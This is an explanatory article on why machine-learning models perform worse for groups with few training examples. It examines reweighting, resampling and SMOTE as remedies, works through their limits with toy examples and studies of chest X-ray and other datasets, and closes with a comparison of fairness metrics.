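# Reweighting and resampling as remedies for sample-size bias in machine learning, and their limits

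## Why models work worse for groups with few examples

Sample-size bias occurs when a machine-learning model performs worse for one group of people because its training data contain fewer examples of that group. Speech recognisers with high overall accuracy make many more errors on minority accents, and face-recognition systems have misclassified darker-skinned women more often than any other group. A shortage of examples is usually the first explanation given for such gaps, and it is sometimes correct.

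Two standard remedies change how much each group counts in training. Reweighting multiplies the penalty for a mistake on each example by a weight, which is usually larger for small groups. Resampling changes how often training draws examples from each group. How much these remedies can help depends on why the model does worse on the small group. Having few examples hurts performance in two ways, and weights affect the two very differently.

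A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes an input, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a prediction, such as the probability of pneumonia. It is trained on examples that come with the correct answer, called the label. A loss function measures the error of each prediction, for instance as the squared distance between the prediction and the label. The training loss is the average loss over all the examples, and ordinary training adjusts the parameters to make it as small as possible, usually in many small steps. At each step, the computer calculates a gradient for each of many examples, which determines the direction and size of the parameter change that would reduce the loss on that example. It then averages these gradients and moves the parameters slightly in the resulting direction.

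A group is any subset of the people or examples in the data, such as one sex, one skin tone or one dialect. Neither the average nor overall accuracy on a test set (examples not used in training) distinguishes between groups. Suppose group A makes up 90% of the test set and group B the other 10%. A model that is right 95% of the time for A and 60% of the time for B has an overall accuracy of 91.5%, which looks good. The gap appears only when someone computes accuracy for each group separately.

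### A small share of the loss

If a training set has 900 examples of group A and 100 of group B, the training loss is 0.9 times the average loss on A plus 0.1 times the average loss on B. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) attributes many systems' poor performance on minority groups to this weighting. Because these groups contribute less to the quantity that training minimises, they tend to end up with a higher loss.

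A toy problem from the same paper shows the mechanism. The model is a single number θ. Everyone in group A has the value −1, everyone in group B has the value +1, and the loss is the squared distance from θ. At θ = 0, each A example contributes a change of −2 and each B example a change of +2. If the groups are equal in size, these cancel and θ stays at 0. With 900 A examples and 100 B examples, the average change is −1.6, so θ moves towards A and settles at −0.8. There the loss is 0.04 for group A and 3.24 for group B. If the loss is the plain distance instead of its square, the result is even worse for group B, because the best θ is −1 whenever A is larger, even with 501 examples against 499.

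More data of the same kind would not help, because θ depends only on the proportions of the two groups. With 900,000 examples from group A and 100,000 from group B, θ still settles at −0.8. Counting each B example nine times returns θ to 0 and gives both groups a loss of 1, but group A's loss was only 0.04 before.

This problem arises only when the groups conflict. If some setting of the parameters gives both groups zero loss, it also gives zero average loss, whatever the groups' proportions. A conflict can also worsen over time. Hashimoto and colleagues model a service whose users leave when it works badly for them. As the badly served group shrinks, so does its share of the next round's training loss, and a system that began by treating two groups equally can end up serving only one of them.

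### A small supply of information

The other effect would exist even if the groups' interests didn't conflict. The model has only 100 examples from which to learn anything about group B that it can't learn from other data, so its estimates are imprecise.

The simplest case is estimating a group's average. If individual values have standard deviation σ, the average of n independent examples has a standard error of σ/√n, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true average. With 900 examples, group A has a standard error of σ/√900 = σ/30. Group B has 100 examples, so its standard error is σ/√100 = σ/10, three times as large. For blood pressure with σ = 15, the estimate is typically off by 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B.

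Reweighting cannot reduce B's standard error. If every B example gets a weight of 9, the sum and the count for B are both multiplied by nine, so the average stays the same. Replacing each B example with nine copies has the same result, because the 900 rows for B still describe only 100 people. Lowering B's standard error to σ/30 would require data from 800 more members of group B.

Fortunately, a model rarely has to learn everything about a group from that group alone. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, work out a case that shows how much the small group can borrow. An outcome depends on d features in the same way for both groups, but each group has its own starting level. When a single linear model learns from everyone, the expected squared error for group g is

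σ² (1 + 1/n_g + O(d/n)),

where n_g is the number of examples from the group and n is the total. The 1 stands for noise that no model can remove. The term 1/n_g is the price of estimating the group's own starting level: 0.01 for our group B and about 0.001 for A. The last term, of order d/n, is the price of estimating the shared pattern, and it is the same for both groups because both supply evidence about it. With 20 features it is of the order of 0.02. A separate model for group B would have to estimate the same pattern from 100 examples, and this term would be of the order of 0.2. So the small group gains a great deal from the large one wherever the two follow the same pattern, and nothing where they do not.

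Data from one group helps another more in some real datasets than in others. Rolf and colleagues fitted a formula of this general form to five datasets. For photographs of animals and vehicles, examples from one group barely helped with the other. For photographs of skin lesions, data from older patients helped with patients under 55, but data from the younger patients did little for the older ones. The fitted values were unstable, and the researchers warn against reading them too literally.

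### Weight and sample share are different things

In an ordinary training set, a group with 10% of the examples gets 10% of the weight in the loss and provides 10% of the information, so the two effects are easy to confuse. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) separates them in a setting where two groups must share one linear model under squared loss. A planner chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 for the first group's error, leaving 1 − λ for the second. If the first group makes up 90% of the population, λ = 0.9 counts every person equally and λ = 0.5 counts the two groups equally. The weight expresses how much each group's errors matter to the planner, while the sample share determines how much evidence there is about each group, so one can collect extra data on a group without caring more about its errors.

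Their error bounds also put a price on weighting a group with few examples. Suppose that the noise and the distribution of the features are the same in both groups, and that the planner knows that distribution. The extra error from having only finite data is then roughly proportional to

λ²/n₁ + (1 − λ)²/n₂.

With 900 and 100 examples, this comes to 0.0010 at λ = 0.9 and 0.0028 at λ = 0.5. Weighting the groups equally nearly triples the estimation error because the model then depends heavily on only 100 examples. With equal weights and 500 examples of each group, the error is again 0.0010. Equal weighting may still be worthwhile with the original 900 and 100 examples, since it moves the model towards a compromise that suits the small group better, but only more data can restore the lost precision.

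Under these assumptions, the extra error is the same for both groups, however unequal the samples, because the same imprecise model applies to everyone. Scarce data produce a gap between groups only if something is specific to the small group, like the starting level in the earlier example, or if its features are distributed so that the same parameter errors cause larger prediction errors for that group.

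*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) gives a worst-case result on how much harm a shortage of data can do when labels are yes-or-no. The task is free of noise, so a perfect rule exists, and the inputs can be split into any number of equally likely pieces. The learner knows nothing else about the task, and an adversary may choose the task after seeing the learning procedure. The result concerns the error rate outside a designated group divided by the error rate inside it, with a minimum value for the denominator to avoid division by zero. For every learning procedure, there is a task on which the expected ratio is at least 1/4.

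The proof splits the region outside the designated group into at least 2n pieces and labels each by a coin toss. A training set of n examples contains points from at most half of the pieces. On the rest, the learner can only guess and is wrong half the time, so its expected error over the whole region is at least 1/4. The ratio's denominator is at most 1, so the ratio is also at least 1/4.

The proof shows that clean data and a solvable task do not guarantee low error everywhere. Than also takes the result as a sign that small groups are harder to learn and that disparity is unavoidable with finite data, but the bound is too weak to show either. It holds for a designated group of any size, and perfect equality, a ratio of 1, satisfies it comfortably.

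The idea behind the proof applies to small groups if we also assume that each group has its own patterns, with unrelated labels. If each group has 200 equally common patterns, a learner trained on 100 random examples from group B misses about 61% of B's patterns and errs on about 30% of B's cases. With 900 examples from group A, it misses about 1% of A's patterns and errs on about 0.5% of A's cases. If the groups had the same 200 patterns with the same labels, all 1,000 examples would count for both, and the error would be about 0.3% for each group.

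### Experiments that varied the share

The best-known direct test is *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), in which Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained neural networks to detect 14 chest diseases in X-rays. The X-rays came from a public US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection of 112,120 images of 30,805 patients. The researchers set the share of women in the training data to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, gave the male and female sets the same number of images of each disease, and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of 48,568 images each. They measured performance for each sex by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. They also checked whether the results held with three network designs and on a second collection, CheXpert.

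Models trained on one sex did consistently worse on the other. Even with a 25/75 split, average performance across all the diseases was significantly lower for the under-represented sex than with a balanced training set. But models trained on a balanced set did about as well on each sex as models trained only on that sex. Replacing half of the men's images with women's did not detectably reduce performance for men, which is what one would expect if most of the relevant patterns are common to both sexes. Because a lower share of women also meant fewer images of women, these results can't be used to separate the effect of a group's share from the effect of its number of examples.

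*Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) used the same two collections, again with 0, 50 and 100% women in the training set, but this time with only one image per patient. The share of women again affected the gap, strongly for some diseases, but did not fully explain it. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), men had better results on the NIH images even when the training set contained only women, while on CheXpert women had better results. Cropping the images to remove breast tissue, a suspected cause, did not close the gap. A physiological difference should not change direction from one hospital's archive to another's, so the more likely causes are features of the datasets, such as wrong labels or differences in image quality.

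In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested when a group's share of the training data matters. They took models that had already learned from a mixed dataset and trained them further on sets of fixed size, varying the group's share from 0 to 100% in eleven steps. They repeated this for many ways of dividing up chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. Going from no examples of a group to only examples of that group changed accuracy by between zero and about 14 percentage points. The share made no difference for old and young patients in the X-ray data, but it mattered a good deal for skin images from different source collections.

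The distance between the model's internal representations of the two groups, among examples with the same label, predicted the effect. Where the representations overlapped, the model was essentially using one pattern for both groups, so examples from either group were enough. In two large radiology models, balancing by sex or race changed little, while balancing by the type of X-ray view or procedure raised accuracy by about 3 points. The result for sex is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding. This may partly be because Alloula and colleagues mostly retrained only the last layer of models that had already seen both groups; when they trained whole networks, the effects were up to ten times as strong.

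Hardly any of these experiments vary the number of examples and the group proportions independently. Elleaume, Vieira and colleagues (2026) did so in *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling*, using models that predict normal brain measurements from age and sex. They used between 5 and 692 healthy people and sex ratios from 1:1 to 10:1. Increasing the sample from 10 people to 50 brought 70 to 80% of the total improvement, and sample size mattered much more than the sex ratio. A ratio of ten men to every woman raised the prediction error by about 0.17 standard deviations, whereas a sample skewed towards younger people raised it by 1.3. Brains change a great deal with age, so a model trained on few older people has little information about what is normal for them.

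### What equal counts leave in place

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides the gap in error between two groups into differences in variance, noise and bias. Variance is the error that depends on which examples happened to be in the training set, and having too little information about a group increases it. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available inputs, so reducing it requires measuring something new about the people in question. Bias is the difference between the model's typical prediction, averaged over many possible training sets, and the best possible prediction. It arises when a model is too rigid to fit both groups, and it includes the error caused when a large group's share of the loss pulls the model toward that group.

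A model can perform worse for one group even when every group has the same number of examples. The groups may differ in their base rates, the share of each whose true label is positive. One group may be harder to learn. Gradient clipping, which shrinks large gradients to a fixed size, may reduce how much the model learns from the group whose examples produce them. The model may have too little capacity, meaning it can't represent a wide enough range of functions to fit every group. If it has enough capacity to fit every training example, almost no loss remains for the example weights to multiply.

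## How reweighting and resampling work

Both remedies are based on importance weighting, which computes an average over one population from examples of another. In the toy problem with 900 examples of group A and 100 of group B, the loss at θ = −0.8 is 0.04 for each A example and 3.24 for each B example, so the training loss is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 3.24 = 0.36. In a population with equal numbers of A and B, the average loss would be 1.64. We can get that figure from the imbalanced data by multiplying each A loss by 0.5/0.9 and each B loss by 0.5/0.1 before averaging.

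The general rule takes one line of algebra. Let q(x) be the probability of example x in the training data, p(x) its probability in the population of interest, and ℓ(x) the model's loss on it. Then

Σ p(x) ℓ(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · ℓ(x).

The left side is the average loss in the population of interest. The right side is an average over the training data, with each loss multiplied by the weight p(x)/q(x). The step fails wherever q(x) is zero but p(x) is not. If a skin-lesion dataset contains nobody over 80, no choice of weights will make it represent them.

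Survey statisticians used such weights long before they were used in machine learning. Horvitz and Thompson proposed an estimator in 1952 that weights each person in a sample by one divided by that person's chance of selection, as bookdown's *Unequal probability sampling* explains. Someone with a 1 in 50 chance therefore counts as 50 people. Kimura and Hino (2024) recount in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* that Shimodaira (2000) applied the same ratio to training predictive models. This was for cases where the mix of inputs differs between training and use, but the relation between input and label stays the same. The weighted training loss then has the right expected value, but it is unstable with small samples because a few examples with very large weights can dominate it.

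In Shimodaira's setting, the weights matter only if the model is too simple to represent the true relation. Given enough data, a model that is flexible enough will learn that relation without weights. Weights also lose much of their effect in models that fit every training example.

### Weights that balance the groups

Group-balanced weights are importance weights for an imagined population in which all groups are equally large. With G groups, each has a share of 1/G in that population. Its share of the training data is n_g/N, where n_g is the number of examples from the group and N is the total. The weight is the ratio of the two:

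w_g = (1/G) / (n_g/N) = N/(G · n_g).

For our two groups, this gives 1,000/(2 × 900) = 0.56 for each A example and 1,000/(2 × 100) = 5 for each B example, so each group has a total weight of 500. Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, use the same formula and point out that the weighted loss is the unweighted average of the groups' average losses. They also note that the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn applies this formula to labels instead of groups when one label is rare.

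Only the ratio between the weights affects where the loss is lowest, so weights of 1 and 9 would give the same θ. The version above uses weights that average 1, which keeps the loss on roughly its usual scale.

The derivation assumes that the training examples from each group are typical of that group. If all 100 examples from group B come from one hospital, a weight of 5 also multiplies the influence of that hospital's scanner and labelling habits.

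Unequal weights also make an average less precise. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

(Σw)²/Σw²,

which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average, provided that individual values vary about as much in one group as in the other. Here Σw is 1,000 and Σw² is 900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5², or about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 360. CRAN's *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, part of the documentation of a package for the statistical language R, gives an equivalent formula from Kish (1965): one plus the variance of the weights divided by their squared mean. This is 2.78 for our weights, and 1,000/2.78 is again 360. The estimation error that Fallah and colleagues' formula gave for equal weighting, 0.0028, is just 1/360.

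With group-balanced weights and two groups, the effective sample size is always less than four times the size of the smaller group. For ten million examples of A and 100 of B, it is less than 400. This figure applies only to the balanced average, since the weights don't change the precision of B's own average.

Reweighting can also balance the groups only partly. Shimodaira's remedy for unstable weights, as Kimura and Hino describe it, is to raise each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, which accepts some bias in exchange for stability. With λ = ½, our weights become 0.75 and 2.24, and group B has 25% of the total weight, compared with 10% without reweighting and 50% with full balancing. The effective sample size falls by a fifth, to 800, whereas full balancing reduces it by nearly two-thirds.

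### Weights that separate group from label

Another common kind of weight has a different purpose. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, were concerned with records of past decisions that favoured one group, such as an employment bureau's data on who got which job. They wanted to train a classifier on data in which group and label are statistically independent, without altering any labels. Their weight for an example is the probability that its combination of group and label would have under independence, divided by its actual frequency:

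w = P(group) · P(label) / P(group, label).

Their example has ten job applicants, five men and five women, of whom four men and two women were accepted. If sex and outcome were independent, accepted women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the data. They make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 30/20 = 1.5. Rejected women get 0.67, accepted men 0.75 and the one rejected man 2. Group-balanced weights would all have been 1, because there are as many women as men.

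Suppose that 270 of the 900 people in group A have a positive label, and 10 of the 100 in group B. Overall, 28% of the labels are positive. If label and group were independent, we would expect 900 × 0.28 = 252 positives in A and 28 in B, so the weights for positives are 252/270 = 0.93 in A and 28/10 = 2.8 in B. The table gives these weights beside the group-balanced ones. Its last column gives the weights that balance all four combinations of group and label.

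| | Examples | Group-balanced weight | Kamiran–Calders weight | Weight balancing all four combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 270 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| A, negative | 630 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 0.40 |
| B, positive | 10 | 5 | 2.8 | 25 |
| B, negative | 90 | 5 | 0.8 | 2.78 |
| Total weight of B | 100 | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| Positive share, A and B | 30%, 10% | 30%, 10% | 28%, 28% | 50%, 50% |
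| Effective sample size | 1,000 | 360 | 964 | 137 |

Kamiran–Calders weights leave B's total weight at 100. They preserve each group's total weight in any dataset, because summing P(group) · P(label) over the labels gives P(group). They remove the link between group and label, while group-balanced weights equalize the groups' total weights and leave each group's base rate unchanged. If a model fits B poorly because B contributes only a tenth of the loss, Kamiran–Calders weights do not increase that share.

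The widely used fairness toolkit AIF360 implements the Kamiran–Calders formula under the name "Reweighing", which could describe any of the three schemes, so it is easy to pick the wrong one. Someone who uses this formula to help a small group will not increase the weight of that group as a whole.

As Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, an example's weight is above 1 when its combination of group and label is rarer than it would be if group and label were independent, and below 1 when it is more common. In B, this shifts weight from the 90 negatives to the 10 positives. In A, it shifts a little weight from positives to negatives, which can increase missed cases in the group with the higher base rate. The whole dataset still has an effective size of 964, but B's falls from 100 to about 74 because its 10 positives now carry 28% of the group's weight.

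Balancing all four combinations is the most drastic choice. Ten people then carry a quarter of the total weight, and positive cases make up half of the weighted data when the true figure is 28%. A model trained this way tends to give probabilities that are too high unless someone corrects them afterwards.

*Mitigating Algorithmic Bias Through Sampling* (Heidarpour Shahrezaei, Loughran and Mc Daid, 2026) compared methods that aim for the Kamiran–Calders group sizes with methods that make all four combinations equally large. On the Adult dataset, which is used to predict whether someone has a high income, the Kamiran–Calders sizes gave the highest overall accuracy. Equal sizes gave the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on positives and on negatives. This is expected, because equal sizes and balanced accuracy both count the two labels equally, while overall accuracy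 does not.

### Repeating, discarding and inventing examples

Resampling reaches the same targets by changing how often training uses each example. Kamiran and Calders offered it for learning algorithms that cannot handle weights. In our example, their version would draw 252 positives and 648 negatives from A, and 28 positives and 72 negatives from B. They tested two ways of choosing which examples to repeat or drop. Uniform sampling chooses at random within each combination of group and label. Preferential sampling first trains a model to rank the examples, then repeats or drops those closest to the boundary between positive and negative, on the theory that discrimination is most likely to have determined the labels of borderline cases.

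Oversampling balances the groups by drawing from B with replacement until B has 900 rows, which makes a training set of 1,800. Each person in B then appears about nine times. Oversampling discards nothing, but it lengthens training and adds no new people.

Undersampling keeps only 100 examples of A and discards the other 800. Training takes much less compute because only 200 rows remain, but the effective sample size falls to 200, compared with 360 for weighting or for repeating every B example equally often. Undersampling is therefore a poor choice when the small group has 100 examples, but more reasonable when it has 100,000.

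Another approach leaves the dataset alone and changes only how the computer draws from it at each training step. Yuan (2026) describes a two-stage procedure in *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*. The computer first picks a class, one of the categories the model has to tell apart, with every class equally likely, and then picks a random example from that class. The procedure works equally well for groups. It balances each batch, the handful of examples used for one step, only on average. A stricter method puts the same number of examples from each class in every batch. *Improved Breast Cancer Diagnosis through Transfer Learning* (2023) applied both kinds of sampler to seven categories of breast tissue.

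Resampling can also balance the groups partially. If the chance of picking a group is proportional to the square root of its size, our groups have chances in the ratio 30 to 10, so B supplies 25% of the draws, the same share it had under the flattened weights with λ = ½.

Heavy repetition can cause overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of patterns that hold for new ones. Yuan trained an image classifier on 100 classes whose sizes ranged from 500 images down to 5. With fully balanced sampling, each image from the smallest class was drawn about 22 times per pass of 10,847 draws, and each image from the largest class about once every five passes. Accuracy was lower than with ordinary sampling for the common, medium and rare classes. When the largest class was only 50 times the size of the smallest, balanced sampling still reduced accuracy for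 the common and medium classes, but not for the rare ones.

SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique that Chawla and colleagues introduced in 2002, tries to avoid exact repetition. It picks an example x from the small group and one of its nearest neighbours x′ from the same group, and then creates a new example at a random point on the line between them:

x_new = x + u · (x′ − x), with u drawn at random between 0 and 1.

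If x is a 40-year-old with a blood pressure of 120 and x′ is a 50-year-old with 140, then u = 0.5 produces a 45-year-old with 130. The new person is plausible only if people between the two resemble both. SMOTE fills gaps between known members of the group, but it can't supply information about members unlike any in the data. Kumar and Rose call the evidence for it mixed at best, especially where the predicted probabilities matter. SMOTE was first used to create extra examples of a rare outcome, which makes a model overestimate how often that outcome happens.

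Kumar and Rose also tested when these methods help by simulating two groups with 5,000 training examples in total. They repeated each setting 1,000 times and trained three kinds of classifier. As in the toy problem, balancing helped only when different rules linked features and outcome in the two groups. In that case, weighting, oversampling and SMOTE all raised the AUC for the under-represented group, while a neural network that generated synthetic people had much less effect. The share of true positives found improved less consistently. When both groups followed the same rule, every method only added noise.

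### The same average step, with different noise

If every training step used the whole dataset, giving B's examples nine times the weight would have the same effect as including each one nine times, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Upsample or Upweight?*. In practice, each step uses a small random batch, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent. Weighting and resampling still have the same expected gradient, but their gradients vary around it by different amounts.

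Random batches often contain few members of a small group, and when a batch contains none, the group's weight has no effect on that training step. If a group makes up a share π of the data, the chance that a batch of size b contains none of its members is (1 − π)^b. *Highly Imbalanced Regression with Tabular Data in SEP and Other Applications* (2025) uses this formula for rare values of the outcome. With batches of 32, the chance is 3.4% for a group that makes up 10% of the data and 72% for one that makes up 1%.

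The other batches vary as well. A random batch of 32 contains 3.2 members of B on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7. If each has a weight of 5, B's total weight in the batch averages 16, with a standard deviation of 8.5. If each draw is instead equally likely to come from either group, the average is still 16, but the standard deviation is only 2.8. Weighting therefore gives B the right influence over many steps, but too little or too much in most individual steps. The work on rare outcomes proposes making every batch match the overall mix of the data, which would remove most of this variation while keeping the weights.

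An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients*, give the variances for a step based on a single example. Let f₁ and f₂ be the two groups' shares of the training data, a₁ and a₂ the shares we want them to have, and g₁ and g₂ their gradients. The average gradient m = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ is the same for both methods. For a single parameter, the variances are

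reweighting: (a₁²/f₁) g₁² + (a₂²/f₂) g₂² − m²

resampling: a₁ g₁² + a₂ g₂² − m².

At θ = 0 in our toy problem, the change is −2 for one group and +2 for the other. With resampling, each step uses one or the other with equal probability, and the variance is 4. With reweighting, nine steps in ten use −2 × 0.56 = −1.1 and one in ten uses 2 × 5 = +10. The average change is zero with both methods, but the variance with reweighting is 11.1. That is 2.78 times as large, the same factor that reduced the effective sample size from 1,000 to 360.

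Li and colleagues state as a theorem that weighting always has at least as much variance as the equivalent resampling, but the formulas above show that this needs some condition on the gradients. If A's gradient is more than three times as large as B's, reweighting our 900 A examples and 100 B examples to give both groups equal influence has lower variance than resampling, because it draws A more often and takes smaller steps on each A example. This can happen if the model already fits B well. The follow-up *Combining resampling and reweighting for faithful stochastic optimization* (2021) uses this dependence on gradient size in a scheme that draws examples with probabilities proportional to the size of their current gradients and weights them to keep the average unchanged.

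### When the noise changes the result

Noise of this kind can lead training to the wrong answer, though it need not matter much, since many small random errors tend to cancel out. An and colleagues constructed an example where it does, using a model with one parameter, θ. Group 1's loss is ½(θ + 1)² − ½ when θ is zero or below, and zero when θ is positive. Group 2's loss is ½(θ − 1)² − ½ when θ is positive, and zero otherwise. Training could settle at θ = −1, which suits group 1, or at θ = 1, which suits group 2. The population is 40% group 1 and 60% group 2, so θ = 1 is better overall, with an average loss of −0.3 against −0.2 at θ = −1. But the training data are 90% group 1 and 10% group 2.

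To correct for this, reweighting gives group 2's examples a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6. Training takes steps of size 0.5 times the weighted gradient. Suppose θ is already close to 1. Nine times in ten, the computer draws an example from group 1, whose gradient here is zero, so θ doesn't change. One time in ten, it draws from group 2, and θ moves toward 1 by 0.5 × 6 = 3 times its distance from 1, which leaves it on the other side and twice as far away as before.

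From θ = 1.1, successive draws from group 2 therefore take θ to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and −2.2. The last value is in the region where only group 1's examples have any effect. Their weight is 0.4/0.9 = 0.44, so each one moves θ gently towards −1, where it stays. Five draws from group 2 take about 50 steps on average, so θ soon leaves the better solution.

Resampling draws from group 2 with probability 0.6, and each such draw halves the distance from θ to 1. Under both methods, the average distance is multiplied by 0.7 per step, counting overshoot as negative distance. But the average squared distance is multiplied by 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.55 under resampling, so θ converges. Under reweighting the factor is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3, so θ is unstable even when it starts very close to 1.

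Smaller steps fix this particular failure. The paper's stability conditions imply that reweighting is stable near θ = 1 for step sizes up to 1/3, and resampling for step sizes up to 2. These limits differ by a factor of 6, which is the weight on group 2. An example with a weight of 6 in effect gets a step six times as long, so a step size that works for the other examples may be far too large for it.

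An and colleagues found a subtler problem with reweighting at smaller step sizes, using V-shaped losses instead of the quadratic ones. Under reweighting, the variance of the gradient is 3.24 near the better solution and only 0.018 near the worse one, while under resampling it is 0.24 near both. A parameter that moves randomly tends to drift from regions of high gradient variance to regions of low variance. In a simulation with a step size of 0.12, θ started near the better solution and moved to the worse one under reweighting, but stayed there under resampling.

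These results depend on large weights, noisy steps and a loss with separate solutions for the two groups. If the loss has a single lowest point, as in our earlier toy problem, reweighting makes θ jitter more around that point but cannot trap θ elsewhere. Larger batches reduce the noise, as does shrinking the steps during training. The analysis mostly covers models with one parameter. For models with many, the researchers could handle only the case where the noise is constant within each region, and they describe the general case as open.

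Their experiments with real data favoured resampling. On records of a bank's marketing calls, with about eight refusals for every acceptance, a small neural network had an average AUC of 0.928 without correction, 0.931 with reweighting and 0.952 with oversampling. On Californian house prices, oversampling reduced the squared error by 23% and reweighting by 10 to 13%. The bank comparison may overstate the benefit of oversampling, though. Training ran for only five passes through the data, and oversampling the acceptances until they match the refusals in number makes each pass nearly 80% longer, so the network trained on oversampled data may have scored higher simply because it trained for more steps.

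Li and colleagues trained translation models for longer, using tens of millions of sentences for English to French and 600,000 for English to Romanian. Oversampling reduced the variance in the size of the gradients from 2.25 to 0.62 and reached a low loss on new sentences sooner than reweighting. Given enough steps, reweighting reached the same loss, and there was no sign that the two methods settled on different solutions in these models. Strong oversampling also began to overfit the Romanian data before the model had finished learning French. Li and colleagues got the best results by oversampling heavily at first and then stopping, whereas Yuan did better by starting with ordinary sampling and moving gradually towards balance. Neither schedule, therefore, looks like a general rule.

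The choice between reweighting and undersampling often depends on how many examples the smallest group has. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) used weights for Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 bird photographs, because the rarest group had only around 100 images and undersampling would have cut every other group to that number. It used undersampling for CelebA, a set of 162,770 photographs of celebrities' faces, because even the rarest group had enough images to train on and the weights needed to balance the groups were so large that they made training unstable.

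## Fairness metrics, and what reweighting does when base rates differ

A balancing method can succeed by one fairness metric and fail by another. To see how the metrics differ, suppose we test a disease model on 1,000 new people with the same make-up as its training data. Group A has 900 people, of whom 270 have the disease (a positive label). Group B has 100 people, of whom 10 have it. The model flags everyone whose predicted risk is at least 50%.

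| | People | Sick, flagged | Sick, missed | Healthy, flagged | Healthy, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 216 | 54 | 63 | 567 |
| Group B | 100 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 81 |

### Metrics from one table of counts

The model correctly classifies 783 of the 900 people in A (216 + 567) and 87 of the 100 in B (6 + 81). Its accuracy is 87% in both groups, so the accuracy gap is zero. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is also 87%.

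The false negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that the model misses. It is 54/270 = 20% in A and 4/10 = 40% in B, so a sick person in B is twice as likely to go undetected as one in A. False-negative-rate parity requires the two rates to be equal, and here they are 20 points apart. The accuracy figures don't show this gap because 90% of group B is healthy, and the model does well on healthy people. Worst-group accuracy would show it if we treated each combination of group and label as its own group, as many researchers do. The lowest accuracy would then be 60%, for sick people in B.

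*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines a stricter condition, equalized odds. It requires equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates, the latter being the share of healthy people whom the model flags. Our model meets the second requirement, since its false positive rates are 63/630 = 10% in A and 9/90 = 10% in B. The paper also defines a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires only equal false negative rates and is therefore the same as false-negative-rate parity. A worked example in *Fairness Metrics* (2020) describes a model that fails equalized odds badly. It flags 70% of the positives and 20% of the negatives in one group, but 40% of each in the other, where its predictions are no better than random guessing.

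Demographic parity means equal rates of positive predictions across groups, whatever the true labels are. Our model flags 279 of 900 people in A (31%) and 15 of 100 in B (15%), a difference of 16 points. When base rates differ, even a perfect model violates demographic parity. Here it would flag exactly the sick people, 30% of A and 10% of B, a difference of 20 points.

It also conflicts with equalized odds. Suppose a model flags a share t of the positives and a share f of the negatives in both groups. In a group with base rate b, it flags b·t + (1 − b)·f of all members, so the difference between the groups is

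(b_A − b_B) · (t − f).

If two groups' base rates differ by 20 percentage points, and the model has a true positive rate of t = 80% and a false positive rate of f = 10% in both, the rates at which it flags the two groups differ by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, or 14 percentage points. This gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the model flags positives and negatives equally often, which would make the model useless.

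A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates, so that 20% of the people assigned a risk of 20% turn out to be positive. It is calibrated within groups if this holds in each group separately. Suppose our model assigns a risk of 76% to everyone it flags and 8% to everyone else. It is calibrated overall, since 222 of the 294 flagged people are sick, as are 58 of the other 706. But 77% of the flagged people in A are sick, compared with only 40% in B, so a doctor who relied on the 76% figure would greatly overestimate the risk for a flagged patient from B.

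If the model caught two more of B's sick patients, it would satisfy equalized odds, but 8 of the 17 people flagged in B would be sick (47%), still far below A's 77%. More generally, when base rates differ, no imperfect set of risk scores can be calibrated within groups and also satisfy equalized odds at every threshold, so someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most for the use in question.

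### Gaps that close because one group gets worse

The gap in false negative rates in our table would close if the model caught two more of the sick people in B, or if it missed 54 more of those in A. The second change helps nobody. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this kind of change levelling down and argue that many current fairness measures suffer from it.

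Zietlow and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, applied existing fairness methods to image classifiers and found that the gaps narrowed because performance fell for every group, most of all for the groups that had been doing best. A gap is the difference between two rates, so reporting only the gap doesn't show whether either group gained or lost. Worst-group accuracy avoids this problem because lowering the better-off group's accuracy can't raise the minimum.

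### How noisy the metrics are in small groups

A group with few training examples usually has few test examples too. If a model classifies 80% of 50 people correctly, the standard error of that figure is √(0.8 × 0.2/50) = 0.057. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about plus or minus 11 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%.

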